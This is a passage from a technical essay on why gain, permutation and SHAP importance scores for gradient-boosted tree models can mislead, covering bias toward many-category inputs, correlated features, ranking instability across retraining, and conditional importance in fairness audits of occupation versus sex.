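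In the second test, only the two-category input was related to the outcome. At the strongest setting, the outcome was positive 30% of the time in one category and 70% in the other, yet the gain score did not identify it. Permutation importance ranked it first in 93% of simulations at that setting, but in only 19% when the rates were 45% and 55%, about the same as guessing at random among five inputs. Permutation scores for uninformative inputs averaged about zero, but they varied more for inputs with many categories, so one of those could rank first by chance.

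This test is extreme because, with 120 rows, the input with the most categories had only about six rows per category. Adler and Painsky (2021), in *Feature Importance in Gradient Boosting Trees with Cross-Validation Feature Selection*, ran a similar test on boosted trees with 6,000 rows. They used one numeric input and four categorical inputs with 10, 20, 50 and 100 categories, and repeated the experiment 100 times. When no input was related to the outcome, the two inputs with the most categories accounted for almost 90% of the gain in two of the three standard programs tested.

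They then made the outcome depend on the ten-category input, with a positive rate of 70% in five of its categories and 30% in the other five. The table shows the share of total importance that input received, which would ideally be 100%.

| Program | Share of gain | Share of permutation importance on held-out data |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gradient boosting | 37% | 95.4% |
| LightGBM | 42% | 95.4% |
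| CatBoost | 91% | 99.4% |

In two of the programs, more than half of the gain went to inputs with no information, even with 60 rows for each category of the largest input. The number of trees probably contributes. The first few trees capture most of the real signal, but later ones can still fit chance patterns in the training rows, and each split that does so adds to the total gain.

Adler and Painsky found signs of the same problem in real data from Amazon, where the task was to predict whether an employee should get access to a resource. The column identifying the resource had 7,518 categories in 32,769 rows, or about four rows per category. It scored high in all three programs, but standard gradient boosting and LightGBM predicted better without it.

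Several remedies change how programs choose or score splits. Strobl and colleagues use a statistical test that accounts for an input's number of categories, and train each tree on rows drawn without replacement. At the weakest setting, these changes raised how often permutation importance found the right input from 19% to 37%. Adler and Painsky choose the input for each split by how well it predicts held-out rows, which gave the informative input 99.5% of the gain. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) corrects a random forest's gain score so that it no longer depends on the number of categories.

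### How encoding can change the winner

Adler and Painsky left XGBoost out of their comparison because at the time it needed a separate zero-or-one column for each category, which made it too slow on their data. XGBoost's *Categorical Data* describes two ways it can now split on categories directly. A one-hot split separates one category from the rest, while a partition split divides the categories into two sets. To find the best partition, the program sorts the categories by the leaf values they would produce and tries only the splits along that order. This saves a lot of time, but it does not reduce the advantage of inputs with many categories, because the search still finds the grouping that happens to fit best.

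The choice between these methods can change which input the program splits on. Suppose the two-occupation example had 100 jobs with 20 people each. In 50 of the jobs, 70% of people succeed and 80% are men. In the other 50, 40% succeed and 80% are women. With partition splits, the program can separate the two kinds of job in one split, for a gain of at least 45, so it again chooses occupation over sex.

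A one-hot split on job can separate only 20 people at a time. Separating a job with a 70% success rate gives a gain of about 0.5, and even separating a job in which all 20 people failed would give only about 6. Splitting on sex still gives a gain of 16.2, so the tree splits on sex first, although job as a whole is the better predictor and sex adds no information once job is known.

The ranking can exaggerate this imbalance. If the analyst created the zero-or-one job columns before training, XGBoost lists each as a separate input. Sex might then rank above every job column, even if the job columns' combined gain were much larger.

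Target encoding avoids the many columns by replacing each category with the average outcome of its members. In the example, jobs become numbers near 0.7 or 0.4, which one threshold can separate. But each person's own outcome is part of the average. In a job with only one person, the encoded value is that person's outcome, so the column can look far more useful in training than it will be on new data. CatBoost reduces this leak by computing each row's value only from earlier rows in a random order, which may help explain why it did better in the simulations.

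An analyst can measure the chance gain by copying the occupation column, shuffling the copy and training the model with both versions. The shuffled column has the same categories with the same number of people in each, but no real link to the outcome, so any gain it gets comes from chance. Repeating the shuffle shows how much that gain varies. If the real column's gain is only slightly higher, its rank is largely due to its number of categories. If the gain is far higher, chance can't explain the difference. In the retraining study, this test would need a shuffled copy of the column with all 582 occupation codes, encoded in the same way as the original.

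## What gain, permutation and SHAP scores measure

Importance scores can disagree even when chance plays no part, because gain is calculated from the training run, permutation importance from the finished model's errors, and SHAP values from its predictions. In the two-occupation example, sex scores zero on gain and on permutation importance, but its score under one version of SHAP is more than a third of job's.

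### Total gain, average gain and split counts

An input's total gain is the sum of the gains from every split on it:

Total gain(j) = Σ Gain(s), over all splits s on input j

XGBoost's *Python API Reference* lists this score as "total_gain". Its "gain" option is the average gain per split, and the default, "weight", is the number of splits. In the R version of XGBoost, however, "Gain" means an input's share of the total gain, so two analysts can report "gain" for the same model and publish different rankings.

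These figures can differ widely in the variant where men do four points better within each job. Suppose the model has ten trees, each with one split, and a learning rate of 0.3.

| | Job | Sex | Sex's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of splits | 7 | 3 | 30% |
| Average gain per split | 14.5 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Total gain | 101.3 | 2.4 | 2% |

The split count gives the tenth tree's splits the same weight as the first's, although the tenth tree's gain is only 0.3% as large. Ten more trees would raise sex's share of the splits to 40% but leave its share of total gain at about 2%. They would also cut job's average gain from 14.5 to 8.5, because the extra splits on job have small gains, even though the model would rely on job as much as before. Total gain is the most sensible of the three measures for ranking contributions.

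Total gain can overstate how much a feature reduces the error. In the original example, where only job matters, job's total gain approaches 88 as the model adds trees, but the squared error falls by only 45. XGBoost records the gain each split would bring if its leaf values were applied in full, then scales those values to 30%. With squared error, this inflates every split's gain by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

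XGBoost also leaves inputs with no splits out of its list. If an analyst trained a model on the original example, sex would be missing from the ranking rather than last.

### Why shares from different models are not comparable

Many programs divide each input's gain by the total gain of all inputs, so the shares add up to one. An input's share therefore depends on every other input in the model. The average share is 4.5% with 22 inputs and 20% with five.

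This is a problem when an analyst removes occupation to see whether the demographic variables are credited with more importance. Suppose the two-occupation example also has an age column that is independent of occupation and sex and reduces the squared error by 5. For simplicity, assume the model fits each input's signal in one split, without shrinkage.

| | Gain with job | Share with job | Gain without job | Share without job |
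|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job | 45 | 90% | – | – |
| Sex | 0 | 0% | 16.2 | 76% |
| Age | 5 | 10% | 5 | 24% |

Removing job from the model more than doubles age's share of total gain, even though job had absorbed none of age's signal. Age's share rises because total gain falls. Only the unnormalised gains show that sex's gain increases when job is removed and age's does not.

### Gain for inputs that play no part in the outcome

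The input that is most informative about an outcome need not be one that determines it, although it is in the two-occupation example. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (2025), Fröhlich, Durst and Behr simulated 1,000 rows in which the outcome was the sum of two inputs plus noise. Those two inputs had a correlation of 0.5 with each other. Three other inputs had no effect on the outcome, but each had a correlation of 0.8 with every other input. Averaged over 1,000 repetitions, a random forest's equivalent of gain was highest for the three inputs with no effect.

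This happens because a real cause has a covariance with the outcome of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while an input with no effect has 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. A tree that can choose among all five inputs will first split on one with no effect, since the gain from a first split depends only on marginal association. When the two causes also had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, their covariance with the outcome was 1.8 and they ranked first. High gain therefore shows that an input was useful where the tree split on it, but not that the outcome depends on it.

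### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ignores how the program built the model. For input j, it is

PI(j) = average of L(y, f(x′)) − average of L(y, f(x))

- L is the loss, such as squared error.
- y is the actual outcome and f(x) is the model's prediction for the original row.
- x′ is the same row with a value of input j taken from another row at random.

In the two-occupation example, the model predicts 0.7 for job A and 0.4 for job B, and its average squared error is 0.225. Shuffling job gives half the people the wrong job, which moves their predictions by 0.3 and adds 0.3² = 0.09 to their expected squared error. The average error therefore rises by 0.045, to 0.270. Shuffling sex does not change the error because the model has no splits on sex.

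The permutation score for job is twice the amount by which job reduces the model's error. A model with no inputs would predict 0.55 for everyone and have an error of 0.2475, only 0.0225 more than the full model. Shuffling job raises the error more than that because the model still predicts 0.7 or 0.4, but often for the wrong people. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves that if the outcome is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, plus noise, and the model has learned those terms correctly, then an input's permutation importance is twice the variance of its term. Job's term is +0.15 or −0.15, so its variance is 0.0225.

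They then work out what happens when several inputs share the same information. Let there be p inputs, each with a correlation of τ with the outcome and ρ with every other input, and let all variables have a variance of 1. By symmetry, the best linear prediction gives each input the same weight, w. An input's correlation with the outcome comes partly from its own weight and partly from the weights of the other p − 1 inputs, so

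τ = w + (p − 1)ρw

Solving for w and doubling its square gives the permutation importance of each input:

PI = 2 [τ / (1 − ρ + pρ)]²

With τ = 0.6 and ρ = 0.8, the scores fall quickly as the group grows:

| Inputs in the group | Score of each input | Sum of the scores | Outcome variance the group explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.720 | 36% |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.204 | 43% |
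| 10 | 0.011 | 0.107 | 44% |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.055 | 44% |

The group becomes slightly more informative while each member's score falls by more than 99%. Adding up the scores doesn't recover the group's importance, because the sum falls too. An input outside the group whose correlation with the outcome is only 0.2 would score 0.08 and rank above every member of a group of five. An analyst could avoid this by shuffling the whole group together.

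Gregorutti and colleagues tested the formula on random forests of 1,000 trees with groups of 2 to 62 inputs and found that the measured scores followed it closely. The formula assumes that the model spreads its weight evenly across the group, which a boosted model may not do. If most splits use one input in the group, that input will score higher than the formula predicts and the others will score lower.

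Correlation can also raise a score. Suppose two inputs each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome. Each scores 0.32 if they are independent, but 1.28 if their correlation with each other is −0.5, because each partly hides the other's effect and the model can separate the two effects only by using both inputs. The same masking occurs when women do better within each job but mostly hold the job with the lower success rate.

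### Rows that could not exist

Shuffling one column can produce combinations that never occur. In *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019), Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model with sex and pregnancy as inputs, where shuffling pregnancy makes the score depend on predictions for pregnant men. In the retraining records, shuffling state would pair many local workforce boards with the wrong state. The model has no training rows with these combinations, so it extrapolates.

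Hooker and Mentch tested how this affects the scores by simulating an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had a weight of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Across 50 tables of 2,000 rows, the scores from random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three inputs with the same weight, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. The scores from linear models kept the right order. When all ten inputs were independent, the rankings from the three kinds of model agreed.

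In a simpler test, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If both are 0.9 in some row and permutation changes x₂ to 0.1, the right prediction is still about 0.9. But some trees in the forest have split on x₂, and they send the altered row to a leaf full of rows where x₁ is also low. Those trees predict a low outcome, and the resulting error counts as importance for x₂.

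Correlation lowers the scores in the formula but not in these results, because the two papers hold different things constant. In the table above, each input's correlation with the outcome stays at 0.6, so the weights must shrink as the group grows. In the simulation by Hooker and Mentch, the weights stay at 1, so a correct model would give the correlated pair the same score as the other three inputs, whatever the correlation. The linear models do this because they extend the same slopes into regions without data. Forests and neural networks make errors in those regions, which push the scores up.

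Both effects can occur in one model. Redundancy lowers an input's score because the model can give it less weight, while extrapolation raises the score by adding errors. The formula worked for random forests, so extrapolation doesn't always dominate. Hooker and Mentch found that the effect of extrapolation shrank with more data and disappeared when correlations were weak, but persisted when they were strong, even with 5,000 rows. They did not test boosted trees, which have the same problem because their leaves also contain only real rows.

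Extrapolation mainly raises the permutation scores of correlated inputs that the model uses, so it is a poor explanation for a demographic variable's low score. It could, though, inflate the scores of occupation and place and so exaggerate their lead over sex. In hourly bicycle-hire records, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature looked important under ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant when they retrained the model on the shuffled data.

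Shuffling only among similar rows avoids many impossible combinations, but Molnar and colleagues point out that it also changes what the score measures. Restricted methods can also produce unrealistic rows. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) predicted one input from another, shuffled only the prediction errors and still got some points outside the range of the data. They add that SHAP values can have the same problem.

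### SHAP values

A SHAP value divides the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Imagine revealing a person's inputs one at a time. Each input gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value becomes known. Because the change depends on the order, the Shapley rule averages over all possible orders:

φ(j) = (1/M!) Σ [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], over all orders of the inputs

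- M is the number of inputs.
- S is the set of inputs revealed before j in a given order.
- v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known.

The ranking score is the average of |φ(j)| over all rows. It measures how far an input typically moves the predictions, but not whether it moves them in the right direction, because the formula doesn't use the actual outcome. An input that the model has merely overfitted can therefore have a high SHAP score on held-out data, even though its permutation importance there would be about zero.

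v(S) is the difficult part because it requires an assumption about the unknown inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call the two versions interventional and observational. The interventional version draws the unknown inputs from the whole population, regardless of the known values, which breaks the dependence between inputs. The observational version keeps that dependence by drawing them from people who share the known values.

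For a man in job A, the prediction is 0.70, which is 0.15 above the average of 0.55. If only his sex is known, breaking the dependence leaves the expected prediction at 0.55, since half of the whole population has job A. Respecting the dependence raises it to 0.64, since 80% of men have job A. Under the second version,

- sex gets 0.09 when it comes first and 0 when it comes after job, an average of 0.045;
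- job gets 0.15 when it comes first and 0.06 when it comes after sex, an average of 0.105.

The same calculation for all four groups gives:

| | Share of people | Job, dependence broken | Sex, dependence broken | Job, dependence respected | Sex, dependence respected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men in job A | 40% | +0.15 | 0 | +0.105 | +0.045 |
| Women in job A | 10% | +0.15 | 0 | +0.195 | −0.045 |
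| Men in job B | 10% | −0.15 | 0 | −0.195 | +0.045 |
| Women in job B | 40% | −0.15 | 0 | −0.105 | −0.045 |
| Average absolute value | | 0.15 | 0 | 0.123 | 0.045 |

For XGBoost classifiers, SHAP values are usually in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure), because the trees' outputs sum to a score on that scale. In log-odds, job's SHAP value of 0.15 becomes 0.63, and sex's stays at zero.

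### What TreeSHAP computes

TreeSHAP is a fast method for calculating SHAP values in tree models. The Python package SHAP's documentation describes two main settings. The "interventional" setting breaks the dependence between inputs, using a background sample of rows to fill in the unknown ones. The "tree_path_dependent" setting needs no background sample. When a tree splits on an unknown input, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of training rows that went each way. Since version 0.47, the default has been interventional if the analyst supplies background data and path-dependent otherwise.

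The path-dependent setting roughly approximates the version that accounts for dependence, but in the two-occupation example it fails completely. The trees split only on job. When a man's job is unknown, the method weights the two branches equally because half of all training rows went each way, even though most men have job A. Sex therefore gets zero, just as it does when the dependence is broken.

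The result would change if a tree split on sex first and then on job within each sex. Given that a person is a man, the method would follow the men's branch, where 80% of the training rows have job A, and would give exactly 0.123 for job and 0.045 for sex. The two trees make identical predictions for everyone, so the difference comes only from the order of their splits. No setting in TreeSHAP reliably gives the version that respects dependence. That version requires a separate estimate of how the inputs depend on one another, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) counts as its main disadvantage.

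### True to the model or true to the data

The original SHAP method was meant to account for dependence between inputs, but in practice it treated them as independent to make the calculation easier. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argue that SHAP should ignore the dependence, as this approximation does. Their example has two yes-or-no inputs that are always equal and a model that outputs the first. Accounting for the dependence gives each input half the credit, although changing the second would never change the output.

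They argue that the entries in a row cause the model's output, and they leave open what causes what in the outside world. If someone changes the entry for sex, the entry for job stays the same, even if sex influences which jobs people get. To measure the effect of one entry, an analyst should therefore leave the distribution of the others unchanged. On this view, the correct score for sex in the two-occupation example is zero.

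Chen and colleagues accept this reasoning when the aim is to be "true to the model". They trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. Rankings that broke the dependence between inputs lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than rankings that preserved it. Telling applicants about an input the model ignores doesn't help them decide what to change.

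The case for respecting dependence between inputs is strongest when the question is about the world rather than the model. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Scores that respect dependence found more of the 40 genes at each point in the ranking, because they also gave credit to genes the model had dropped. This is useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests, who wants to find the genes that affect the response regardless of which near-duplicates the model kept.

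In another test, Chen and colleagues predicted deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. Body mass index was not an input, but it received credit when the SHAP calculation accounted for dependence between features, because it correlates with the inputs the model used. They suggest using this property to detect when a model implicitly relies on a sensitive variable that its developers left out.

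One objection to this use is that the scores depend on which variables the analyst chooses to list. Adding body mass index to the list lowered the scores of the other inputs even though the model was the same. In the gene experiment, there was also a faster alternative. A linear model that shares weight among correlated genes did about as well with the version that breaks dependence, and it trained in seconds, whereas estimating the dependence took six hours. Both experiments used linear models, so they don't show how well either approach would work with boosted trees and hundreds of occupations.

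*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version, which uses causal assumptions to decide when one input should change the expected values of others. If sex influences job in the two-occupation example, sex gets a score of 0.045. If an unmeasured common cause produces the association instead, sex gets zero. The result is easier to interpret, but the analyst must already know the causes.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions "a source of controversy". They have different uses in the study of absorption. Breaking the dependence between inputs correctly gives sex a score of zero, because the model doesn't use it, but a coin flip recorded for each participant would also score zero. Preserving the dependence gives sex 0.045 and the coin flip zero, so it can separate an absorbed variable from an irrelevant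 one. However, it can't show whether sex adds anything once job is known, because sex gets credit in this example without adding anything.

### Why modest gaps get small scores

In the variant with a four-point gap between men and women within each job, once the model has learned the four success rates, shuffling sex gives half the people the wrong sex and moves their predictions by 0.04. This adds ½ × 0.04² = 0.0008 to the average squared error. Shuffling job still adds 0.045. The gap between the jobs is 7.5 times the gap between men and women, but job's permutation score is 56 times as high because the score depends on the square of the gap.

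SHAP values don't square the gaps, so sex does better on them:

| | Job | Sex | Sex's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total gain, ten trees | 101.3 | 2.4 | 2% |
| Permutation importance | 0.045 | 0.0008 | 2% |
| SHAP, dependence broken | 0.15 | 0.02 | 12% |
| SHAP, dependence respected | 0.129 | 0.061 | 32% |

The first three scores mainly reflect the four-point gap within jobs. The last also credits sex with part of the information it carries about job, so that score reflects more of the overall 22-point gap.

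For two groups of equal size, an analyst can recover the gap within each job by taking the square root of twice the permutation importance. Here, that is the square root of 0.0016, or 0.04. This works only if the gap is the same in every job and the model has learned it correctly.

Both scores also depend on group size. If a share q of the population belongs to one group and the model's predictions for the two groups differ by d, other inputs being equal, the permutation importance is 2q(1 − q)d². A 10-point gap scores 0.005 when the groups are equal in size, but only 0.00095 when one group is 5% of the population. The SHAP score with dependence broken is 2q(1 − q)d, so it falls by the same proportion, from 0.05 to 0.0095. A 10-point disadvantage for a 5% minority therefore has a permutation importance only slightly higher than that of a four-point gap between two halves of the population.

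## How far a ranking changes when the model is trained again

Gain, permutation importance and SHAP values each describe one model. Training again with another random seed, or on a slightly different sample, may give equally good predictions but a different ranking. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) warns that researchers who each rely on a single model can draw different conclusions from identical data. In the two-occupation example, however, this variation between training runs has almost nothing to do with why sex ranks low.

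### Importance over all good models

The best model for that example predicts success for 70% of people from job A and 40% of people from job B. Here is a slightly worse one:

| | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 70% | 50% |
| Women | 60% | 40% |

These predictions are 10 points off for the fifth of people whose job is unusual for their sex, and correct for everyone else. The model's average squared error is 0.227, less than 1% above the best model's 0.225. But it predicts a 10-point gap between men and women in the same job, and shuffling sex raises its error by 0.003, compared with zero for the best model. Shuffling job raises its error by 0.024, about half as much as in the best model.

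Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, measure importance over a Rashomon set, which contains every model whose expected loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. For each model, they divide the loss after shuffling an input by the loss before, so a value of 1 means the model doesn't rely on that input. The lowest and highest values in the set form a range. If the highest value is low, an analyst can drop the input with little increase in loss. If the lowest value is high, every model in the set relies heavily on the input.

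Among all possible models of job and sex whose error is within 1% of the best, the importance of sex ranges from 1.00 to 1.015 (counting values below 1 as 1) and that of job from 1.10 to 1.33. Job therefore ranks above sex in all of these models.

The result depends on the margin. Most of the variation in success is unpredictable, so a 10% margin would admit even a model that predicts 55% for everyone, and both ranges would then start at 1.

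Fisher and colleagues used a 10% margin to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts. They modelled the scores of 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the error by 1.00 to 1.56, depending on the model. Shuffling age, prior offences and whether the charge was a felony multiplied it by 1.77 to 3.61, so every good model of that type relied more on the second group. But they add that prior convictions can act as a proxy for race, because arrest rates differ between races. Race could therefore be strongly linked to the COMPAS score even though the range for race and sex was low.

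Such a range is hard to calculate for most kinds of model. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can now list every good model for single decision trees and generalized additive models, but have only incomplete samples for types such as neural networks. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) found that the range was also unstable when the rows were resampled, and proposed combining importance scores across both good models and resampled tables.

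Listing all the near-optimal models, where that is possible, shows how misleading the ranking from one model can be. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the ranking from the best tree with the ranking from the best 10,000. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset but −0.22 on a banking dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.64.

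### Retraining boosted trees

With boosted trees, the practical approach is to train many models and compare them. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* did this on simulated tables of 5,000 rows and 50 inputs, arranged in ten groups of five. The outcome was a weighted sum of the ten group averages plus noise, with weights from 2.0 down to zero. The researchers generated 50 tables at each level of correlation and ranked the inputs by SHAP value in several ways, including these four:

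- One tuned model, the best of 30 with different settings.
- One very long model of about 15,000 trees.
- The average over 30 models that differed only in their random seed.
- DASH, which trains 200 models with random settings, discards the poor ones and averages over a varied selection, typically about 12.

The table shows the average Spearman correlation between the 50 rankings from each method. It is 1 if all the rankings are identical and about zero if they are unrelated.

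| Correlation within groups | Tuned model | Very long model | Average over seeds | DASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.975 | 0.973 |
| 0.5 | 0.974 | 0.967 | 0.979 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.958 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.9 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.978 | 0.977 |
| 0.95 | 0.952 | 0.927 | 0.980 | 0.977 |

At high correlations, the single models become less consistent, while the averages stay about as consistent as before. The differences are small, probably because most pairs of inputs come from groups with clearly different weights, so their order rarely changes.

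The paper attributes the very long model's poor performance to sequential training. This is only partly convincing, because that model trailed the tuned model by 0.017 when the inputs were uncorrelated and by only 0.020 at a correlation of 0.9. It also predicted less accurately, with a typical error of 0.73 against 0.61, so overfitting may explain much of the gap.

Some of the disagreement comes from the data. In a smaller experiment at a correlation of 0.9, the researchers trained models on every combination of seven tables and seven seeds. For the tuned model, the seed accounted for 41% of the variation in importance scores and the table for 38%. For DASH, the shares were 16% and 74%. Averaging over models removes much of the training noise, but it doesn't remove the variation that comes from having only one sample of people.

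The averages also scored higher on accuracy, about 0.988 against 0.978 for the tuned model. Accuracy here means agreement with a ranking that gives the five inputs in a group equal credit. Averaging tends to even out credit, so part of this advantage comes from how accuracy is defined, as the paper acknowledges. Equal credit is reasonable in the simulation, where the five inputs have equal effects, but it would be wrong for job and sex if the question were which of them improves the predictions once the other is known.

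Retraining made far more difference on real breast-cancer data, which has 30 inputs and 21 pairs with correlations above 0.9. With the same rows each time, agreement between rankings was only 0.376 for the tuned model. Averaging over seeds raised it to 0.862, and DASH raised it to 0.925. On California housing data, with eight inputs and weaker correlations, DASH raised agreement only from 0.969 to 0.978, an increase that could be due to chance.

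### Why no ranking can have every desirable property

In May 2026, Caraker and colleagues proved that a ranking of correlated inputs can't always have all three of these properties:

- Faithful: if a model gives one input more importance than another, the ranking puts that input higher.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model.
- Complete: the ranking puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

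A feature ranking cannot be complete, stable and faithful to every model if income is more important than debt in one model and less important in another. A complete ranking must put either income or debt first. If it puts income first, a stable ranking must do the same for the second model, but a ranking faithful to that model must put debt first, which is a contradiction. If it puts debt first, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

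The proof assumes that two such models exist, and its conclusion follows almost immediately from that assumption. It is harder to establish when they exist. The paper argues that they do when training is random and favors neither input, and the two inputs are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them would leave the pattern of the data unchanged. Each input then has a probability of one half of ranking above the other. Correlation alone is not enough, although the paper's subtitle mentions only "collinearity".

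Without row or column sampling, XGBoost produces the same ranking from the same data whatever the seed, but changing the data can still change the order. The researchers trained 50 models with the same seed, each on a different sample of 80% of the breast-cancer rows. Of the 435 pairs of inputs, 45 changed order in more than 10% of comparisons, which is the paper's definition of an unstable pair.

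An analyst can avoid the contradiction by allowing ties. The paper recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and treating two inputs as tied if their average scores are too close to separate. For a given pair, keeping the chance of a wrong order to 5% takes about 2.7(σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the average difference between the two inputs' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models.

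For two measures of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98, the formula gives about 120 models. In the experiment, averages over 25 models still disagreed about their order 30% of the time. The paper reports no disagreement with averages over 50, but the experiment had only 50 models, so those averages probably all used the same ones.

### Which pairs change places

The flip rate is how often two separately trained models disagree about the order of two inputs, so 50% is a coin flip. Caraker and colleagues simulated pairs with different correlations and different gaps between their effects on the outcome:

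| Correlation | Equal effects | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.2 | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 53% | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 52% | 44% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | 48% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 48% |

Inputs with equal effects swap places in the ranking about half the time at every correlation in the table. At correlations of up to 0.7, a difference of 0.2 in effect is enough to keep the order the same.

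The figures for higher correlations are less reliable because the paper's results conflict. In a second test at a correlation of 0.9, two inputs with effects of 1.1 and 0.9 never flipped, although the table gives a flip rate of 48% for a gap that size. In another test, inputs with effects of 1.5 and 0.5 never flipped at a correlation of 0.95, where the table gives 27%. The results agree that near-equal inputs flip and that a large enough difference prevents this, but they disagree on how large the difference must be when inputs are nearly duplicates.

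Job and sex are far from equal predictors in the two-occupation example, because sex adds nothing once job is known. In a sample of 2,000 people, sex could be chosen for the first split only if the 200 women in job A had fewer successes than the 200 men in job B. The expected numbers are 140 and 80, which differ by more than six standard errors. Job would therefore rank first with practically any sample and seed, and this almost perfectly stable ranking would not show the 18-point gap in success rates between men and women.

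In real data, the ranking of correlated features can also stay stable when the model is retrained. In 32,581 loan records from Lending Club, an American lender, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history were correlated at 0.86. The researchers found no unstable pairs of features, because age contributed about three times as much as credit history. The stable order doesn't show how important credit history would be in a model without age.

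We therefore can't tell from a ranking's stability whether occupation and place have absorbed demographic signal. If Jacobs and Canedy trained their model again with new seeds, previous occupation would probably still come first, and race and sex would probably still be near the bottom, whether occupation and place had absorbed a large demographic gap or there had been no gap to absorb. An unstable ranking is no more informative. In the two-occupation example, sex and a recorded coin flip might swap places from one sample to the next, even though only sex is related to success.

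Averaging over models doesn't help either, because if 25 models each give sex a score of zero, the average is also zero. DASH might give sex some credit, but only because its column sampling gives each tree 10% to 50% of the inputs, so some trees would not include job.

### What the theorem means for audits

Caraker and colleagues apply the theorem to audits that use SHAP rankings to check whether a model relies on a proxy for a protected attribute such as race. In their example, postcode is a proxy for race and correlates with income. One trained model might rank postcode third and another eighth, so two auditors could reach opposite conclusions. In the abstract, they call such audits "provably unreliable under collinearity".

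The theorem applies only when the proxy and the other input have similar importance as well as a high correlation, and only to audits of a single model that depend on which of the two ranks higher. The warning is sound under those conditions. Changes in ranking can also affect individuals. In a simulation with five correlated types of income, 43% of 6,602 rejected loan applicants got a different main reason for rejection depending on which of 25 models was used.

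The paper also reports at least one unstable pair of correlated inputs in 52 of 77 public datasets. Near-ties are therefore common, but the reliability of an audit for race or sex depends on whether the relevant proxy is in one.

When a demographic variable is used alongside a much more informative occupation variable, the importance ranking changes little between training runs but can miss a demographic gap in the predictions. Two auditors of the two-occupation model would agree that it relies on job and ignores sex, and training 100 more models would only make them more confident. They would be right about how the model calculates its predictions, but its average predictions for men and women differ by 18 points. The auditors could see this gap by comparing the averages, without using an importance score.

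## Conditional importance

Sex ranks below job in nearly every training run of a model of the two-occupation example. But the ranking doesn't show whether sex adds a little to the predictions or nothing. Conditional importance measures this directly, as the drop in predictive accuracy when a model loses the information that only one input supplies.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define it for input j as

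CI(j) = R(all inputs except j) − R(all inputs)

where R is the expected loss of the best possible model that uses those inputs. In the two-occupation example, the best model with both inputs has an average squared error of 0.2250. Without job, the best model predicts 64% for every man and 46% for every woman, and its error is 0.2394. Job's conditional importance is the difference, 0.0144. Removing sex doesn't change the best model, so sex scores zero.

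Yasenov and Adams-Cohen contrast conditional importance with marginal importance, which compares a model that uses only one input with a model that predicts the average for everyone. Marginal importance is 0.0225 for job and 0.0081 for sex, the same as their first-split gains per person. Both inputs score 0.0081 less on conditional importance, which leaves out the information they share.

Conditional importance can also exceed marginal importance when inputs matter only in combination. If the outcome is the product of two independent inputs, Z and W, plus noise, and both inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, each input has a marginal importance of zero and a conditional importance of 1. Adding a proxy that has a correlation of 0.9 with Z reduces Z's conditional importance to 0.19 and leaves W's at 1. The proxy's conditional importance is zero.

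### Shuffling within groups of similar rows

One way to estimate conditional importance is to restrict the shuffling step of permutation importance. For example, the analyst can shuffle jobs only among people of the same sex, rather than among everyone, so that each sex keeps its own mix of jobs.

Two men picked at random have different jobs 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), and so do two women. A different job changes the prediction by 0.3, which adds 0.09 to the expected squared error. Job's score is therefore 0.32 × 0.09 = 0.0288, compared with 0.045 under ordinary shuffling. Exchanging sex among people with the same job changes no predictions, so sex scores zero. In the variant where men do four points better within each job, the exchange changes 32% of the predictions by 0.04, so sex scores about 0.0005.

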